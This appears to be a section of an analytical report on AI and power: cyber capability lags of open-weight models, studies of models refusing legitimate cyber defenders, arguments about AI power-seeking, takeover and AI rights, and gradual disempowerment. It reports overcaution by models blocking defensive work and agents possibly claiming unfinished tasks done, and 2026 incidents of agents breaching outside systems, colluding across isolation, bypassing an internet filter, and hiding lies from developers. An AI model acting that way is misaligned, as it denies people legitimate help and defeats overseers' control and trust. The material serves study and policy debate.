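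In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as exploiting websites and working out how a program functions. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

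The second kind of test measured how far a model could get on its own through a simulated attack. One attack, on a corporate network, had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and not among the best even when it was released. Its lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range.

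Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. A shorter lag could leave defenders with more unfixed flaws. For example, if those with early access fix 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, they fix 34 per cent in four months, 52 per cent in seven and 65 per cent in ten. Some fixes also take a long time. The one for PHP took ten weeks from the discovery of an exploit, more than half of a four-month lead.

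If the lag of 4 to 7 months applied to the restricted models, open-weight equivalents of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026, and equivalents of Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns against relying on this kind of projection. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps, so defenders may have longer than these dates imply.

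They may also have less time, because attackers can try to get into the closed models. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, hackers attacked OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, in October and exposed some customers' access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services. The AI companies worked with those customers to cancel the keys.

Open-weight models also cost less to run. AISI estimates that one long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Anthropic's models, though repetition helps little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

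AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Real networks can contain decoys such as fake login details. In tests by Horizon3, a security company, 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for human hackers. So defenders can use decoys to make AI-driven attacks less effective even after losing their lead in AI.

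### When refusals stop defenders

A model that refuses to help attackers may also refuse defenders, who ask about the same malware and security flaws. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request therefore had a legitimate purpose.

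The study compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. It used text patterns to detect refusals, and counted advice to consult a professional and answers too vague to act on as refusals too.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Strengthening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |
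| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |

Claude refused 19.5 per cent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 6.6 per cent. The models refused defenders who said they had permission more often than those who didn't (21.8 per cent against 11.6 per cent). Part of this gap may arise because people are more likely to mention permission when their request sounds dangerous, but the refusal rate still fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent when the researchers reworded the same requests to leave out the claim. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, because attackers often make them too.

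A person can reword a refused request or do the job by hand, but an AI agent working alone may be unable to do either. If refusals of different tasks were independent, an agent that had to analyse malicious software and then strengthen the system would get through both steps only 37 per cent of the time. It might also report that it had finished when it had not.

The study doesn't show how many attackers the same models would have stopped. Its rates also can't be applied to 2026 models, because developers have changed their safeguards. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, and OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra's extra checks may sometimes stop legitimate defensive work.

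Two companies met such refusals during real attacks. In July, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the work involved submitting many real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the attackers' data and any stolen passwords in-house.

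In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) says that the switch delayed the response and that most organisations lack the skill to make it at short notice. He writes for Talos, the security research arm of Cisco, which sells security products. OpenCode had a similar experience during a 48-hour attack in October, when commercial models helped at first but began refusing once the investigation reached code that might be malicious.

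### Why refusals may still be worth it

Bianco argues that attackers face no such penalty, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. This is true of some attackers but not all. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes an attack in February 2026 in which someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to exploit weak passwords on a large scale. Better refusals might have stopped this person, who may not have known how to run and adapt an open-weight model.

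The contest model can show when refusals weaken attackers enough to outweigh the harm to defenders. Suppose a commercial AI adds 2 to the strength of either side, and refusals reduce this gain in proportion to the share of requests refused. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to get round its cyber restrictions. The table uses that figure for attackers and two of Campbell and colleagues' refusal rates for defenders. The rates come from different models and tests, so the results are only illustrative.

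| Share of defenders' requests refused | Attackers use the commercial model | Attackers use an open-weight model that doubles their strength | Attackers use an open-weight model that triples their strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 43.8% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

If the commercial model refused nobody, both sides would have a strength of 3 and the chance of staying safe would be 0.50. Refusals therefore help defenders when attackers have no alternative or only a weaker one, even if the model turns away many legitimate requests. Once an open-weight model is just as good, refusing defenders only does harm. A safeguard that protects people when a model is released can leave them worse off a few months later, unless the developer loosens it as open-weight models catch up.

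### Whom a limit binds

The effect of a limit also depends on who obeys it. In the next table, the strongest AI triples a side's strength and an open-weight model doubles it.

| Rule | Defence | Attack | Chance of staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone may use the strongest AI | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Nobody may use AI, and everyone complies | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Nobody may use AI, but attackers use an open-weight model | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
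| Only approved defenders may use the strongest AI: their own chance | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| The same rule: other defenders without AI | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| The same rule: other defenders with an open-weight model | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

A limit that everyone obeys leaves the balance where it was but removes the risk from the AI itself. If the strongest AI has a 10 per cent chance of turning harmful, letting everyone use it gives 0.45 instead of 0.50. But the limit has to take effect before a capable open-weight model appears, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A ban on open-weight models would also have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to investigate the attack on it.

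Law-abiding people get the worst result in the table if they are the only ones who obey the limit. Reserving the strongest AI for approved defenders avoids this result for those defenders, but its overall value depends on how many people they protect. If everyone else has no AI, reserved access beats open access only when approved defenders protect more than five eighths of the population. This favours giving access to companies that make widely used software, as Project Glasswing did, because one fix to a web browser protects everyone who installs it. Reserved access does less for a town whose water company runs old equipment that nobody else uses.

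Approval also takes time. When hackers attacked OpenCode, it had already applied for Daybreak Blue, and it happened to gain access during the attack. Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion piece by two law students, proposes that the US government arrange emergency access for victims, monitored and limited to perhaps 72 hours. The government already knows many of the likely applicants, since nearly 7,800 organisations that run critical infrastructure use its free scanning service. The students expect the law against lying to a federal agency to deter impostors, but it would do little to deter hackers in other countries.

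Wider access would protect more organisations but also give attackers more accounts to steal or obtain by fraud. OpenAI has nonetheless committed $1 billion to subsidised access and training for defenders. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* justifies this by the need to close security gaps before attackers use them. Anthropic has also widened its programmes. Cybernews' *Reddit cybersecurity pros fear Anthropic’s AI plan could hollow out cyber* quotes security workers who worry that free tools will make their industry dependent on a few suppliers and remove the junior jobs in which people learn the work. These online forum comments don't show that this has happened. Still, a team that has lost its own skills is less able to cope when a supplier's model refuses to help.

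Bianco recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse requests and keep another model ready in case one refuses. An open-weight model on a team's own computers may be several months behind the best models, but no supplier can withdraw it in the middle of an attack.

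## Whether the real cases are zero-sum

In the contests between attackers and defenders, people decided what each side's AI was for. AI systems might also compete with people for their own ends. Several researchers expect this from capable systems with the wrong goals, and if they are right, almost any option left to such a system could make people worse off.

### Why capable agents might seek power

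Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument in six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science and strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what power would do for them.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
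3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but look attractive anyway.
4. Some systems that people put to use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
5. The problem grows until almost everyone has permanently lost power.
6. This loss destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5 per cent, an estimate he called highly unstable. A year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

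The fourth step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, help with almost any goal. An AI with a flawed goal would have a reason to seek them even if it had nothing against people. Carlsmith contrasts this with ordinary faults. An AI that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of two towns does harm without seeking power. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to plan its deliveries, or stopped engineers from taking it off the grid. Engineers can repair an ordinary fault, but a power-seeking AI would try to prevent the repair.

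Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment as an example of simple AI systems discovering the value of resources. OpenAI trained two teams to play hide and seek. The designers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, yet the hiders learned to take control of blocks and ramps. They even locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use those ramps to climb over walls. But hiders and seekers have opposite goals. An AI with an unrelated goal would have less reason to take things it didn't need, though in the gridworlds, agents with unrelated goals still came into some conflict over positions.

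Alex Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, explained in *Human values are complicated and fragile*, makes the broader claim that when the best plan for a misaligned goal is catastrophic for people, this tends to be because the plan involves gaining power. Turner derives this from two claims. The first is that people who keep control of the future can still do reasonably well, so a catastrophe requires them to lose control. The second is that an AI normally has a reason to take control only if this helps with its own goal.

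Turner allows for exceptions. An AI that valued human suffering would do harm for its own sake, and one that mismanaged a power grid might set off a nuclear war by accident. A reader also pointed out that Turner's claim is ambiguous. Power-seeking could be the usual cause of catastrophe even if removing it wouldn't make a misaligned AI safe. Similarly, people sent to the moon without equipment tend to die from lack of oxygen, but oxygen alone wouldn't save them. The reader took Turner to mean the stronger claim, that the catastrophe would not happen without power-seeking. That claim matters for restrictions because it implies that designers could prevent most catastrophes by removing the incentive to gain power, even if they never got the AI's goal right.

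The conjecture is hard to test on existing systems because it concerns the best possible plan for a goal in a complex world, and current systems rarely find such plans. Marklund and colleagues observe that most recorded cases of AI systems exploiting a badly specified objective have been benign. This doesn't refute the conjecture, but it leaves the argument about incentives as its main support.

### Why people and an AI cannot both have the last word

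Turner illustrates the conflict with two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. They have the same reward function, but Ogre cannot use the resources that Giant holds, so each could gain by removing the other.

People and an AI can both become richer, but they can't both get their way when they disagree. Suppose they disagree about whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. Economic growth can give both of them more electricity, money and land elsewhere, but the valley will either be flooded or not. If people get their way in 70 per cent of such disagreements, the AI gets its way in the other 30 per cent, however rich everyone becomes.

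People and the AI could divide control by subject, with people deciding about valleys and the AI about train timetables. But a railway through a valley would fall under both subjects, and somebody would have to settle who decides about it. Control over a government raises the same difficulty. Ministers can share out departments and budgets, but an order for an AI to stop running the police must either take effect or fail.

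Final control is zero-sum between people and an AI only when they disagree and neither will give way. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. An AI that accepts correction is like one of these friends, because it can have great influence without taking the final decision away from anyone, whereas an AI that won't defer can gain final control only at people's expense.

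Losing final control could still leave people better off for a time. Suppose, as an invented example, that people have 100 possible goals, of which 90 require wealth and 10 require final control over something.

| | 90 goals that need wealth | 10 goals that need the last word | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep control | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| AI takes control and shares the wealth | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 |
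| AI takes control and shares nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Human POWER rises from 0.51 to 0.72 if the AI shares, but people can no longer make it share. They are better off on average only if the chance it keeps sharing is above 71 per cent. A measure of human POWER based only on current wealth would not reflect the risk that it stops.

### Whether useful means pursued

Tarsney examines the idea that agents seek power, assuming only that they want something and maximise expected utility. He represents an agent's power in a situation as the set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the set in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

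Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to rank them by power. A version of one of Tarsney's examples has four possible outcomes. The agent can rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise the chance of one to a half and leave the others at a sixth each. The table shows the best expected utility for two kinds of agent.

| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Favours one outcome |
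|---|---|---|
| Likes three outcomes (worth 1) and dislikes one (worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Likes one outcome (worth 1) and dislikes three (worth 0) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses to rule out the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please chooses to favour the good outcome. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict agents' choices when nothing is known about their goals. Turner's POWER ranks every situation, but only because someone first chose a distribution of goals.

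The prediction becomes much stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because that would help with almost every goal. Suppose that taking control is worth 1 to an AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and leaving things as they are is worth u. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds u. An AI that expects 0.8 from cooperating with people would need a chance above 80 per cent, while one that expects 0.1 would need just over 10 per cent. In a world with many rivals of similar strength, the chance is small and failure would leave an agent much worse off, so Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power may be little help in predicting what AI agents will do there.

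Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for expecting catastrophe conflates three increasingly strong claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says the argument needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

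Carlsmith had answered a similar objection by noting that most people don't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. In his view, people seem uninterested in power mainly when it is hard to get. His example is compatible with the bank robbery example, because robbing a bank hurts someone and collecting a cheque needn't. Whether an AI would seek power at other people's expense depends on how much weight it gives to those who would lose.

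Thorstad expects advanced systems to give them enough. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could identify what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence of how an AI would act during a long task when nobody has asked it a moral question.

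He also raises three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which show that most reward functions favour keeping options open:

- The theorems support the claim that agents avoid being switched off, but not the claim that they would disempower humanity to avoid it.
- A designer could replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent might count sheep for ever. The theorems then imply that most goals favour Dreamland. If they are right, the danger has an easy remedy. If a sensible agent would see no difference between Dreamland and being off, counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.
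- The theorems count how many rearrangements of an agent's values would favour an action. Someone who wants to help an old lady across the street doesn't become more likely to harm her because there are many ways of harming her and only one of helping.

The last objection is the most damaging, because an AI's goals aren't random. Training makes some goals much more likely than others, though not necessarily the safe ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that developers have strong incentives to build agents with open-ended goals. An agent trying to maximise pleasure everywhere, for example, would always benefit from more money and influence, unlike one that only wanted to have fun tonight. They add that an AI guided by a mix of habits instead of one goal could still learn to plan, and so notice that power was useful. They accept that establishing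 the risk would require extensive empirical evidence.

Carlsmith and Turner are therefore right about agents with open-ended goals, little concern for people and a good chance of winning. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show how common such agents will be. Limiting an AI's access to money, computers and weapons lowers its chance of winning, which is useful whatever its goals are. The break-even formula for a single option gives a similar result. If people would lose 0.5 by granting an option to a misaligned AI and gain 0.01 by granting it to an aligned one, they should grant it only if the chance of alignment is above 98 per cent.

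### What AI agents did in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence about how current agents behave. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test scored them.

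Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The tests were supposed to be self-contained, but Anthropic had set them up wrongly. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

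Both companies responded with limits. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. After the September incident, it announced a wider pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and later shelved the release of a new model. Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The incidents support the claim that agents sometimes pursue useful things they have no permission to take. A narrow aim, such as doing well on a test, was enough to make access to someone else's computers useful, without anyone having to give the agents a desire for power. The incidents also weaken Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, since a model that can explain why an action is wrong may still take that action while working on something else.

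But the agents were taking tests that rewarded breaking into computers, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how an assistant that books train tickets would act. None of the published findings shows an agent trying to gain lasting control over people. The rivalry was also limited, because information about how a test works is not scarce. Hugging Face would have lost nothing if OpenAI's agents had obtained that information by asking OpenAI. Instead, it lost control over its own systems, and its staff had to spend time responding.

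The developers could still stop their agents, but not always quickly, because an override doesn't help much until the developer knows there is something to stop. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Carlsmith calls events like these warning shots and gives reasons not to rely on them. Developers may train away the behaviour they saw without changing what caused it. If they penalise an AI for lying, for example, it may learn to tell only the lies that developers won't detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting which actions people will notice. Fewer incidents in 2027 could mean that the agents have become safer or that they have become better at avoiding detection.

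### What trade could change

Even an AI with different goals may prefer making deals with people to fighting them. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that current law makes that preference less likely. An AI cannot own anything or enforce a promise, so it has little to gain from staying peaceful, and people who understand this have a reason to strike first. Invented payoffs illustrate the problem, with the people's payoff given first.

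| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1 each, although peace would have given them 4 each. The conflict is therefore not zero-sum.

As a remedy, *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AI systems some rights that companies already have, namely to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. The two sides could then make many small trades that benefit both. Suppose trade adds 2 to each side's payoff from peace, making it 6. Attacking a peaceful partner gives only 5, so neither side would want to start a war with a partner it trusted.

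Trust is still necessary, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. With a peace payoff of 6, keeping the peace is better only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade adds 4 instead of 2, that threshold falls to 25 per cent. More valuable trade therefore makes peace easier to reach, but it doesn't rule out war.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that a simple right not to be harmed needlessly, like the protection the law gives some animals, would have little effect. In the table, it would add nothing to the payoff from peace.

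For trade to keep the peace, several conditions have to hold:

- The AI must want things that people can supply, and care enough about the future to value later trades.
- People must be able to keep their promises to the AI, even when breaking one would be popular.
- Courts must be able to enforce contracts against the AI as well as for it.
- Taking what people have must cost the AI more than it would gain over trading for it.

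The main objection is that the last condition could fail as AI improves. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but this doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger one will let it keep its land. Suppose a farmer grows 10 units of food on an acre and needs 6 to live, which leaves at most 4 to trade. If an AI could get 100 units from the same acre, it would gain at least 96 more by taking the land than by trading with the farmer. Trade protects the farmer only if the AI would have to give up more than 96 units to take the land. An AI with near-absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, would have to give up almost nothing.

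Denying an AI access to weapons and to the systems that run the power supply can make it harder for the AI to seize land, so trading remains its better choice for longer. A rule against AI systems owning anything may instead make trading less attractive, since an AI with nothing to lose has less reason to keep the peace. But property can also make an AI stronger, because the earnings that give it a stake in peace could pay for the computers it would need to win a war.

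Proposals for AI rights differ on how much control people should keep. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and of the computing resources it needs to exist. An AI might value these rights as protection against other AI systems as well as people. But if people may never take away an AI's computing power, they may be unable to stop it when something goes wrong. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) avoids some of this conflict by arguing that taking an AI offline temporarily need not harm it permanently. On that view, an AI could have a secure legal status while people kept the ability to pause it.

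### When AI makes some people stronger than others

People can lose power to other people who use AI, as well as to AI itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma that arises if AI becomes far better than people at all intellectual work. Such an AI may take control if it is misaligned, but if it does exactly what its operators want, they may take control of everyone else. They could use it to seize power secretly or to persuade the public to accept them as leaders.

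Success at alignment makes this second danger worse, because a would-be dictator cannot carry out a plan with an AI that ignores instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse easier, though they think other techniques could in principle avoid this. Their dilemma assumes that one AI could dominate humanity. If several groups had systems of similar strength, each could resist the others, but more people might try to take over.

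Goal overlap and responsiveness have to be measured for particular people. An AI that obeys a president perfectly has high goal overlap with the president and perhaps low overlap with the president's opponents. A limit on the AI may protect the opponents' freedom to organise, even though it makes the president less able to govern.

Restrictions can also treat stopping an AI differently from commanding it. Suppose any given official has a 10 per cent chance of abusing an AI that could run the police. If one official can command it alone, the risk of abuse is 10 per cent. If three officials must all agree to every major operation, the risk falls to 0.1 per cent, provided their motives are independent. If all three belong to the same faction, requiring them to agree may offer little protection. Letting any one of them halt an operation protects the public further, but the chance that at least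 one official would misuse this veto is 27 per cent. That risk may be acceptable if a wrongful halt only delays an arrest, but much less so if the AI is coordinating a rescue.

### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose influence without any AI or dictator trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

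Taxes illustrate this, again with invented figures. Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue a year, 70 of them from taxes on wages. If half the workers go on strike for a year, the government loses 35 per cent of its revenue. AI then replaces most of the workers and doubles total revenue to 200, but only 20 of this comes from wages. A strike by half the remaining workers now costs the government 5 per cent. The government could afford to pay everyone a generous income, but if it stopped paying, it would have less reason to fear a strike.

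Governments funded by oil are a partial comparison. Political scientists have long argued that these governments have less need to listen to their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. But oil wealth hasn't had the same effect everywhere. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Similarly, people who still have votes, courts and shares in the companies that own the AI would be in a much stronger position than people who had relied only on their labour.

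Kulveit and colleagues worry that these protections could weaken together. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on influencing politics, and AI systems that write much of what people read can affect which laws seem reasonable. Small losses add up, as they did with the successive AI systems built to maximise clicks, even though each change may look harmless on its own. For example, a company that replaces ten clerks hardly alters the balance of power, and its customers gain from lower prices.

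Turner's conjecture leaves this possibility out, because it covers one capable AI at a time and not the wider effects of many people using similar systems. Thorstad's objections don't rule it out either, since the process doesn't require an AI to value power. But the argument holds only if AI replaces most human work and does so faster than people can find other ways to make institutions respond to them, and neither is certain.

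Ordinary limits on AI may do little to preserve people's influence. An accounting system with no internet access and a reliable off switch can still replace an accountant. A manager could switch it off but has no reason to, because competitors would keep using theirs. Measures that might preserve people's influence, such as spreading the ownership of AI companies more widely or protecting the vote, change institutions rather than what any AI can do.

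### Four situations compared

These arguments apply to different kinds of AI use. The table compares four of these uses by the conditions that determine whether people gain or lose from limits on AI.

| Situation | Goal overlap | Rivalry | Response to people | Outside threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistants | High with the user, lower with bystanders | Usually low | Quick, if the user pays attention | The assistant may help people cope |
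| Agents with broad access | Good on the task, uncertain beyond it | Moderate, over accounts, computers and security | Possible, but people may notice too late | Attackers may have similar agents |
| AI near decisive power | Uncertain, and even small gaps matter | High over final control | Only if the AI continues to accept it | A rival's AI may be just as dangerous |
| Economy-wide replacement of human work | High between each AI and its owner, lower with people in general | Low over goods, high over influence | Each AI obeys, but institutions listen less | Competitors punish anyone who slows down |

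Supervised assistants are the furthest from zero-sum. When an assistant types for a man who cannot use his hands, nobody else has to lose anything. The exceptions mostly involve bystanders, such as when an assistant blocks a corridor or writes an angry message to somebody's partner. A rule limiting those actions leaves the rest of the help in place.

Agents with broad access produce large gains and occasional serious losses. An agent that can search a company's whole network may find a dangerous flaw or create one. The incidents of 2026 involved such agents and suggest that people should limit where an agent can go before they rely on their ability to stop it. Such limits needn't be zero-sum. If a test runs on computers with no route to the outside world, Hugging Face is safer and the developer can still learn how well its agents hack.

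An AI near decisive power comes closest to being a zero-sum case, because either people can overrule it or they can't. Even then, the payoffs may not be opposed, since people and the AI might both prefer a stable agreement to a war that destroyed what each of them wanted. But the AI could abandon the agreement once it no longer needed people, so they would have to secure their protection while they could still refuse to cooperate. An outside threat makes this harder, because a government that fears another country's AI may hand control to its own AI before it has good evidence that it could take that control back.

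Replacing workers with AI across the economy could make nearly everyone richer and still leave most people with less say. A limit on one company's AI would probably move business to its competitors, so the limit would have to cover all of them to preserve anyone's job. Even then, people would give up cheaper goods and perhaps better medicine to keep their bargaining power. Someone with savings and political connections might reasonably refuse that exchange, while someone whose only leverage is the ability to stop working might accept it.

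A single AI system can belong to more than one of these situations. An AI that drafts letters for a clerk and waits for approval before sending them is a supervised assistant when the clerk starts using it. If ten thousand offices adopt it and then stop hiring clerks, it has become part of the replacement of human work, even though it has gained no new abilities and still waits for approval.
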